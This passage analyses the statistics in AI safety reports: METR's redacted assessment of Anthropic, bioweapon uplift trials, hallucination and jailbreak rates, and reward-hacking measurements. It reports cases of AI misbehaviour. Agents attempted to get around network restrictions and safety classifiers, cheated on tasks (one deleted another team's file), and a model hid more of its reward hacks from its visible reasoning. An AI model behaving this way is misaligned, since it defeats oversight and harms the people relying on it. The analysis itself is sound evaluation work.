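METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include measures of training progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

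METR's terms allowed it to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A reader therefore knows roughly what is missing, which is seldom true when a developer leaves a result out of a launch post. But the reader can't check METR's reasoning, and METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

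The redactions don't obviously favour a flattering result. In a safety report, a company would benefit from hiding signs of rapid acceleration, but the same details could also help its competitors, so it would redact much of the same material for either commercial or public relations reasons. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full evidence is stronger than the part it could publish. METR itself was more reserved, writing that much of what it saw had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too.

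Relying on METR's judgement makes its independence more important. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also reported that Anthropic had withdrawn from a planned check of how the company divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

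Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with much of what METR had found. According to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the removed material was commercially sensitive.

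Anthropic changed its public position within days. In a securities filing early that November, quoted by Cotra, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis, so the filing doesn't settle whether the July models had already reached a factor of 2.

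## Biology uplift trials: ratios from a few participants

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people do a task, whereas Anthropic's staff surveys recorded opinions about what a model could do. Researchers give one group an AI model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how well they do the same task. The first group's improvement over the second is the uplift. AI developers use these trials mainly to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the groups are often very small.

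Most developers have not published even a small trial. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic.

### Opus 4 and a ratio of 2.53

Anthropic described that trial in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

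The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%, and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's and reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and one of 5 times or more a significant additional risk. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need stricter safeguards, but that Opus 4 was too close to rule them out.

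The second decimal in 2.53 is false precision, because the ratio would have reached 2.8 if one person in the control group had scored 20 to 25 points lower.

The thresholds are also hard to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%, which is impossible if the rubric stops at 100%. The card's alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, is also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points.

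A ratio also depends on how many easy points the rubric contains. If everyone had earned another 10 points for trivial steps, the averages would have been 35% and 73%. The gap would still have been 38 points, but the ratio would have fallen to 2.1. This matters because Deloitte had updated its rubric since Anthropic's previous trial. Under the new rubric, the uplift for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53 times.

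### An interval for a ratio

Anthropic does not define the ± figures in the card. They could be standard deviations of participants' scores, standard errors of the averages, or the margins of 95% confidence intervals. Elsewhere, Anthropic calls a similar figure a "margin of error", which usually refers to a 95% confidence interval.

A ratio of two noisy averages is less certain, relative to its size, than either average, because errors in both affect it. An error in the control average changes the ratio more than an equal error in the Opus 4 average, because the control average is smaller. If the true control average were 20% instead of 25%, the ratio would be about 3.2, and if it were 30%, the ratio would be 2.1. A 5-point error in the Opus 4 average would change the ratio by only 0.2.

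Suppose the ± figures are 95% margins. An approximate interval then takes four steps:

1. Divide each margin by 1.96 to get the standard error, which is 6.6 points for both groups.
2. Divide each standard error by its average. This gives a relative error of 26.5% for the control group and 10.5% for the Opus 4 group.
3. Combine the two as √(0.265² + 0.105²), which is 0.285.
4. Multiply by 1.96 to get 0.56. Errors in a ratio multiply instead of adding, so convert this to a factor, e^0.56 = 1.75, then divide and multiply 2.53 by it.

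The resulting interval is 1.4 to 4.4. The table shows the same calculation for the other two meanings, assuming nine people in each group where the group size matters.

| Meaning of ± | Standard error, control group | Interval for Opus 4 (2.53) | Interval for Sonnet 4 (1.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4.3 points | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin | 6.6 points | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
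| Standard error | 13 points | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The last row is probably wrong. A standard error of 13 points with nine people implies a standard deviation of 39 points. If scores run from 0% to 100% and average 25%, a standard deviation that large would require most people to score near 0% and a few near 100%.

Even the intervals in the first two rows may be too narrow, because the calculation is rough when the denominator is this uncertain. Fieller's method, which is more exact for ratios, gives 1.6 to 5.4 for Opus 4 in the second row. None of these intervals accounts for disagreement about the grading.

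About 86% of the uncertainty (measured as variance) in the Opus 4 ratio comes from the control group. Doubling that group would have cut it by almost half, while adding people to the Opus 4 group would hardly have helped.

The trial is still good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, because the 38-point gap is about six standard errors in the first row and four in the second. It gives little evidence of whether the true ratio is above or below 2.8.

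### GPT-4 and a finding of no significant effect

A small sample also weakens a reassuring result. In January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported a trial of GPT-4 with 100 people. Half were biology experts with doctorates and half were students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of the experts and half of the students to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, which made four groups of 25. Participants answered written questions on five tasks, and outside experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

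On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

That verdict depended on a correction for multiple comparisons, which accounts for the false alarms that arise when researchers run many tests. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two levels of expertise, so 50 comparisons were possible. If there were no real effects, 50 unrelated tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 92% chance of producing at least one false alarm. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a result counts as significant only if a result at least that strong would have less than a 0.1% chance of occurring without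 a real effect.

The correction makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people in each group and a single test, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.7 standard deviations. At the 0.1% threshold, the gain has to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance, which is very large for a study of people. OpenAI acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects.

OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that this was the obvious test to run. He argued that the correction suits researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, but this study began with the hypothesis that the model makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had understated a risk, probably by accident. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic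 Scientists*, also identified the correction as the core of the criticism.

Marcus has the better case on overall accuracy, because OpenAI's post doesn't name a main measure chosen in advance. A single test needs no correction if the researchers chose it beforehand, but picking total accuracy after seeing the results would be a form of selection. A compromise would be to correct for ten tests, one for each combination of measure and expertise level. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the result would be statistically significant after that correction, because OpenAI's footnote doesn't give the p-value.

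Some of Marcus's own figures are weaker than he suggests. He notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compares this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if those in the GPT-4 group were more skilled by chance, they would tend to lead on all five. He also writes that experts were four times as likely to succeed on one task with GPT-4, but that ratio comes from four successes out of 25 with GPT-4 and one out of 25 without it. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 33, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to GPT-4 about 17% of the time.

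His more general point is that a non-significant result does not show there is no effect. By writing "at most", OpenAI claims an upper limit, which a significance test does not provide. A confidence interval does, and a rough one can be calculated from the footnote. OpenAI used one-sided tests, so if the footnote refers to the experts, their 0.88-point gain must be at least 1.68 standard errors. The standard error is then no more than 0.52 points, and the 95% interval extends no higher than about 1.9 points. OpenAI's conclusion holds if a gain of 1.9 points out of ten counts as mild.

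OpenAI itself made part of Marcus's argument. It wrote that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, but that missing a real effect may be far worse in a test for dangerous abilities.

### Ten people and four hundred answers

Two more trials with novices appeared in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier trials for "extremely small sample sizes", such as 8 to 10 participants. Its 57 participants had little or no biology experience, could use several leading models at once, and had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

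According to the abstract, people with the models were "4.16× more accurate" than those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as many right answers. The gap between the two ratios grows with the starting score. If people had been right half the time without the models, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean 81% with them, or 1.6 times as many right answers.

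The sample is also smaller than 57 for most of the tests. Only ten people answered the written questions, alternating between having the models and not having them. The planned allocation comes to about 400 answers, or 40 per person. Alternating is a good design because each person's ability affects both sides of the comparison. But 400 answers from ten people are much weaker evidence about novices in general than one answer each from 400 people would be.

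The other 47 people worked on coding tasks, usually one each. The study's largest gap was on one of these tasks, where people with the models averaged 0.778 and people without them averaged 0.167. The paper lists 15 participants for this task. If it was scored pass or fail, the averages fit seven successes among nine people with the models and one among six without them, which also adds up to 15. The ratio of the two averages, 4.7, would then have an interval from about 0.8 to 29.

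Another of the paper's tables fails the reverse GRIM check. The table gives the percentages of participants who showed various behaviours, "based on 57 participants", but the smallest totals that could produce all the percentages in each column are 77 with the models and 68 without. The table may count a person once for each set of questions, which would be reasonable but would make the label wrong.

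One of those percentages appears in the abstract, where "most participants (89.6%)", or 69 of 77, reported little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues describe the same figure as the share who gave no indication of difficulty, so people who never mentioned the subject count as having found it easy.

### Nine successes in a trial of 153

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, either with the internet alone or with AI models as well. Before the trial started, they registered their main outcome, the share of participants who completed a set of three core tasks, so they could not choose a more striking one afterwards.

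Four of 77 people with the models succeeded, compared with five of 76 without them. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. For a yes-or-no outcome, the precision of a ratio depends mainly on the number of successes, and this trial had only nine.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people to succeed without the models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the much lower success rate they actually saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would have needed roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance.

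Other results in the trial favour the models. People with the models did better on four of five tasks and on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is useful, but it is less protected against selection than the registered outcome because they chose the statistical model after seeing the results.

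The clearest single result depends on which participants are counted. On one task, 53 of 77 people with the models succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 without them, which narrowly misses significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with the models and 40 of 64 without them, which is significant (p = 0.025). It would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four tasks in the secondary analysis. Hong and colleagues report both versions.

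The two 2026 studies don't necessarily conflict, because one measured written answers and the other measured laboratory work, and a model could help much more with the first. A ratio from a written test, including the 2.53 for Opus 4, therefore doesn't estimate how much more often people would succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations.

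### Costs and precaution

Developers have good reasons for keeping these trials small. OpenAI had to pay and vet participants, build secure software, and supervise the experts in person after confiscating their phones. It also limited the number of participants because every trial exposes a new group to dangerous information.

Large trials are also slow. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared six months later, after developers had released newer models. Ho and Berg suggest running in-depth trials at regular intervals, such as every six months, instead of for every release. Anthropic says it may skip "high-effort" studies such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

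Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also describes a smaller laboratory study by the company, a 2024 pilot with eight people, in which access to Claude made no visible difference. Anthropic said the pilot was very small and gave no strong evidence either way. It also said it was co-sponsoring a larger study, apparently the one with 153 people.

The same post defends the decision on Opus 4 as a precaution. Anthropic added safeguards because it could no longer rule out a serious risk, although it had not measured one. This is a sound use of a small trial, because a developer can justify a precaution without knowing the exact ratio if the interval for the uplift includes the danger threshold. Ho and Berg criticised the published details but still thought the safeguards largely justified.

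The same argument can't justify leaving safeguards out, because that requires an interval that stays below the threshold. Sonnet 4's interval stays below it if the ± figures are standard deviations but reaches 3.0 if they are 95% margins. Anthropic also disclosed that the trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. The trial alone was not enough to support Anthropic's decision, but the company had other evidence, including an assessment by Deloitte's experts.

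A small group can be enough when the result is far from the threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which people with biology doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol with Claude Mythos Preview. The company had decided that an average below 1.8 critical errors would be notable, and the 12 participants averaged 4.3. Even the best participant made two, which is above the threshold, so the exact average hardly matters.

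That card also gives the size of every group: 12 people with Mythos Preview, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 6 with only the internet. But in the comparison between models, people with the older Opus 4.5 made fewer errors than people with Opus 4.6 (5.6 against 6.6). Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, although everyone had 16 working hours. With ten people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

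### Three chemists and a safety finding

Anthropic concluded that its September 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. It had reached the same conclusion about the previous model, Mythos 5, but called it "a much less clear judgment" than before.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence that month thought Anthropic's conclusion was probably right but objected that it depended too heavily on a few people's judgement. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these assessments, and only three assessed chemical weapons.

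The system card's chemistry ratings come from only three experts, too few to settle much. Experts scored the model's help from 0 (no more useful than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). According to Anthropic, two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a 3 on this scale, and the third gave it a 0. The average is 2, a score none of them gave. For biology, the text gives a median of 2 but not the number of experts, so readers have to count the dots in a chart to find it.

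Anthropic adds that no expert has yet given a model a 4. In April, it said it would treat top scores from a third of the experts, and at least three of them, as a meaningful sign that a model might have reached this level. If nine experts all give lower scores, the zero-failure calculation shows, at the 95% level, that up to 28% of similar experts could still give a 4. For the three chemists alone, the limit is 63%.

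Along with the ratings, reviewers documented specific mistakes, such as figures wrong by a factor of ten. A few well-documented mistakes can show that a model is unreliable even when the panel is small, but not how often it fails or whether a more skilled user would catch the errors.

Another exercise compared five teams, two led by specialists and three by general biologists, all with help from the model. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. Five teams are too few to test that conclusion, because even if both specialist teams had beaten the other three, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in ten. The small sample doesn't favour Anthropic's safety finding, since a model that closes the gap between generalists and specialists is more worrying.

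The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* says these assessments have drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks" because new models keep passing them. The outside reviewers asked Anthropic to recruit more experts and develop new automated tests. They were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it had given outsiders early access to check other risks. An outside assessor with the unpublished data could at least report how many experts took part and how much they disagreed.

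## Failure rates near zero and the missing denominator

The rarer a failure is, the more trials it takes to measure. Three chemists can show that a model makes mistakes, but it takes thousands of checked answers to show that it almost never does. Developers and software sellers often publish rates close to zero without giving the number of checks, and some don't say what the rate is a share of.

### Fewer than one in 100,000

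Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. According to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), the company also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same limit. Since both limits are the same round number, Pieces may have been quoting an upper bound rather than two measured rates, but this is only a guess.

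By the 3/n rule, a company needs to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support a claimed rate below 1 in 100,000 at the 95% level. One failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 summaries, and two raise it to about 630,000. At five minutes per summary, checking 300,000 takes 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of one person's working time. The 300,000 figure assumes that the checker catches every severe error. A checker who misses half of them would need to read 600,000 summaries.

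Pieces had enough summaries for such a check. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it would have had to check about one in 18. At the advertised rate, all 5.4 million would contain no more than about 54 severe hallucinations.

The claim, which Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes as "<1 per 100,000", also lacks a unit. If Pieces counted individual statements, and a summary contains 20 of them, the same rate would allow a severe error in one summary out of 5,000, and only 15,000 summaries would be needed to support the claim.

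In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals that used the software, including at least four in Texas. State law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces instead signed an agreement. Healthcare Dive reported that the company said this was not a financial settlement. The agreement requires Pieces either to explain clearly in its advertising what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. It lasts five years, though Texas can end it after one.

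Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. No court ruled on the rate's accuracy, so the settlement is not evidence of the true rate.

### 98% accurate on the wrong text

A large sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population, as with the bar exam percentiles. Workado advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

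Sampling error can't explain that gap, because a detector that is right 98% of the time makes about two mistakes in 100 texts, not 47. The FTC attributed the gap to the training data. Workado had advertised that it used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. But according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025), the complaint alleged that the company had used only academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. The detector might have scored 98% on many more abstracts and still failed on blog posts.

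The 53% figure also needs a denominator. The FTC describes it as accuracy on general-purpose content, and Inside Global Tech as accuracy on AI-generated content that isn't academic. If people wrote half of the test texts, a coin toss would score 50%. If AI models wrote all of them, 53% is the share of AI text that the detector caught, and the test didn't measure how often it mistakes human writing for AI text.

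Even if the 98% figure is correct, a teacher can't tell from it alone how many accused students are innocent. Suppose the detector is right about 98% of human texts and 98% of AI texts, and students used AI for 50 out of 1,000 essays. It flags 49 of those 50, but also 19 of the 950 that students wrote themselves. So 28% of the accused students are innocent.

In August 2025, the FTC approved a final order that bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detectors unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for the claim.

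### Completions, sessions and jailbreaks

System cards contain many failure rates near zero. To interpret one, a reader needs to know what it is a share of, how many prompts or conversations it covers, how many attempts the tester made at each prompt, and who or what judged the results.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic summarises how the model behaved during internal use. Monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers) and, less often, attempts to use a service without permission. Anthropic puts the rate at "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". A completion is one response from the model, but the summary doesn't give the number of monitored completions. The rate would fit nine incidents in 100,000 completions or 9,000 in 100 million.

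Counting incidents per completion also makes the rate look small, because an agent can produce hundreds of completions during one long task. If a session has 200 completions and incidents occur at random, a rate of 0.01% per completion means an incident in about 2% of sessions. If incidents come in bursts, fewer sessions have one. The summary also omits whether people or a program identified the incidents. Readers can look for these details in the card's section on internal deployment monitoring, but they can't interpret the summary figure by itself.

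In the same paragraph, Anthropic writes that monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), malicious actions or oversight evasion. Without a denominator, a reader can't use this zero to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The zero also depends on definitions, because Anthropic did see attempts to get around safety classifiers, which some readers would call oversight evasion.

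Anthropic reports another zero in its September card, writing that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Claude Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. How reassuring this is depends on how many people tried and for how long, and Anthropic gives neither number beside the claim. Even after many attempts, a zero would be weaker evidence here than in a medical trial, because attackers learn from their failures. They can also share a method that works, so one success may be enough to make the safeguard useless.

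Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch post from June, reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger "in less than 5% of sessions" on average. The same safeguards passed questions to a weaker model on 8% of benchmark tasks, which is compatible with the first figure because a session and a benchmark task are different units. But the session average covers everyone, including people who never ask about biology or computer security. If one session in ten touches on those subjects and all the triggers come from those sessions, the safeguards could interrupt almost half of them. A biologist would therefore need the trigger rate for sessions about biology.

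Gray Swan, an outside security company that pays people to attack AI models, has published a better example. On the front page of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online in December 2026, the company reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, by 4,508 people against 26 models. It defines an attempt as one user message. Readers can therefore check the division and know what the rate is a share of. The figures appear beside a November competition whose ranking lists only 24 models, so it is unclear whether the ranking omits two models or the counts cover something slightly different.

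| Figure | Share of what | Count printed beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, under 0.01% | monitored completions inside Anthropic | none |
| Fable 5, under 5% | sessions | none |
| Fable 5.1, no critical jailbreak | no rate given | none |
| Gray Swan, 2.8% | user messages from attackers | 157,308 of 5.7 million |

Gray Swan (2025) gave similar counts for a competition it ran with a British government institute in spring 2025, reporting about 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The fall from 3.4% to 2.8% is not evidence that models became safer, because the models, attackers and forbidden behaviours had all changed.

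### One attempt or a hundred

A rate per attempt understates the danger from someone who keeps trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for four of Gray Swan's published rates.

| Model and test | One attempt | Ten attempts | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, November competition | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
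| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical weapons | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological weapons | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological weapons | 6.2% | 47% | over 99% |

Real attempts aren't independent, and Gray Swan's own counts show how far off that assumption can be. Its attackers sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 attackers did. Those 1,179 averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others probably sent only a few messages, but skill must also vary a great deal. The table therefore overstates a typical attacker's chance of success and understates a skilled attacker's.

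### Who decides what counts as a failure

For large tests, the judge is often another language model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used one to look for cheating in its own evaluations. It revised the automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found. Because the monitor can miss cases, the institute asks readers to treat its rates as lower bounds.

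Missed cases matter most when failures are common, and false alarms matter most when they are rare. If r is the true failure rate, s is the share of failures that the judge catches, and f is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

A judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers will give a failure rate of about 48% when the true rate is 60%. When the true rate is 0.5%, it will give 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and about seven in ten of the flagged answers will be false alarms. Without false alarms, it would give 0.4%. A reported failure rate below 1% therefore means little unless the tester has measured the judge's false-alarm rate to at least that precision, or people have reviewed the flagged answers.

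### A thousand runs in 25 scenarios

Gray Swan's tracker also ranks 20 models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behaviour known as reward hacking. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

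OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

Gray Swan defines the 62.8% rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Faisal describes it as a share of scenarios, which can't be right, because 62.8% of 25 is 15.7. One variant per scenario would give 125 runs, which doesn't fit either, because 62.8% of 125 is 78.5. If every scenario has the same number of variants, the published rates require at least eight, which makes at least 40 runs per scenario and 1,000 per model. This arithmetic doesn't apply if the number of variants differs between scenarios.

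A thousand runs sounds like a lot, but runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, just as answers about the same reading passage do. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent observations such data are worth with the formula

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. The table assumes 1,000 runs, 40 for each scenario. Its last column compares Astra's 0.8% with Fable 5.2's 4.1%, treating the two models' results as unrelated.

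| Correlation within a scenario | Effective sample size | Standard error of Flash's 62.8% | Gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.5 points | 4.8 standard errors |
| 0.2 | 114 | 4.5 points | 1.6 standard errors |
| 0.5 | 49 | 6.9 points | 1.1 standard errors |
| 1 | 25 | 9.7 points | 0.8 standard errors |

A correlation of only 0.2 removes almost nine tenths of the information, and Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 is then no longer statistically significant. In an average over 25 scenarios, one scenario in which an agent always cheats adds 4 percentage points to its cheating rate, so the 3.3-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 could come entirely from a single scenario in which Claude models cheat and OpenAI's don't.

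The 62-point gap between Astra and Flash is more than six standard errors, even if clustering is so strong that each scenario counts as a single observation. Flash must have cheated more than Astra in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios. Faisal also reports that the seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tracker is good evidence for large differences like these, but weak evidence for the order of the models near the top.

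Astra's 0.8% would be eight runs out of 1,000. If all eight were in the same scenario, the agent cheated in one scenario out of 25, and the Wilson interval for the share of similar scenarios in which it would cheat runs from 0.7% to 19.5%. If they were spread over eight scenarios, the agent cheats rarely but in many situations. The average is the same in both cases, so a company that wants to use the model needs a table of results by scenario to know which is true.

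### A fall of 61%

Developers also report failures as a percentage change from an earlier rate, which doesn't show how easily chance could have produced the change. A fall from five incidents to two is a 60% reduction, but if nothing had really changed, chance would produce a split at least that favourable about 23% of the time. A fall from 5,000 to 2,000 is also a 60% reduction, and chance would practically never produce it.

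Google published a subtler example in October 2026. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of cheating. Google had mistakenly penalised a model during training for shortcuts that appeared in this reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and each figure has a different denominator.

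| Change during training | Denominator |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking fell by 61% | how often such words appeared at the start |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26% | how often such features appeared at the start |
| Hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | all reward hacks at that point in training |

The other two figures suggest that the model had become less honest, though someone who saw only the 61% might conclude the opposite. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the telltale features. It would have failed to mention 11 of the first 100 and about 46 of the later 126. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

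That is a drop of about 10%, so the 61% can't be the fall in the number of shortcuts the model discussed. A 61% fall would have taken the mentioned shortcuts from 89 to 35. Since they still made up 63.6% of the total at the end, the total would have dropped to about 54, but the evidence from the solutions suggests that it rose. The 61% is a fall in the number of words, and a model can use fewer words while still mentioning most of what it does.

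Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the process that assigned the penalties. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the fall. But this compares only one run of each kind, and separate training runs can differ by chance, so measuring the size of the effect would take several of each.

Google volunteered the contrast. It could have printed the 61% alone, and no outsider would have had the data to object.

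The three figures don't include the share of tasks on which the model took a shortcut. If that share started at 1% and rose by 26%, silent shortcuts went from about 0.1% of tasks to 0.5%. If it started at 30% and rose by the same proportion, they went from about 3% to 14%.

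## How common the omissions are, and how much a cue proves

Most published scores come with less detail than Google gave about its training run. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, surveyed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, mostly from a community database that collects scores from leaderboards, developers and outside testers. They sorted the results into 50,461 entries, each covering one model, one benchmark and one way of scoring it. In 96.5% of entries, at least one of the settings needed to repeat the test was missing.

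For an ordinary benchmark, the only settings on the list are the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model may write. For agents, the list also includes the harness, the test plan and the limits on the agent. The token limit was missing from 95.6% of entries and the temperature from 93.9%. The number of runs and the number of questions aren't on the list, so the 96.5% doesn't measure how often developers omit the details that reveal a small sample or a best-of-k score.

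The database held scores from both the developer and an outsider for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records 0.0%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the reporting gap is more severe when developers report on themselves.

The zero is suspicious, though. With two settings for each of 180 pairs, a single filled-in setting would normally give 0.3%, so the developers' records must have been practically empty. Yet some developers do publish such settings, including three groups in the earlier comparison of reasoning models who tested at a temperature of zero. The survey counts a setting only if it appears in the database record, so a temperature printed in a developer's appendix counts as missing if whoever copied the score left it out. Outsiders' results may suffer less from this, because the database can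 import them directly from testing software that logs the settings.

Another of the survey's headline figures has the same weakness. The median benchmark had only 3 of its 28 documentation fields (10.7%) filled in. But the database held a detailed description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description had 93% of their fields filled in, and the others had 11%. So the median benchmark is probably one that the database doesn't describe, regardless of what its makers published.

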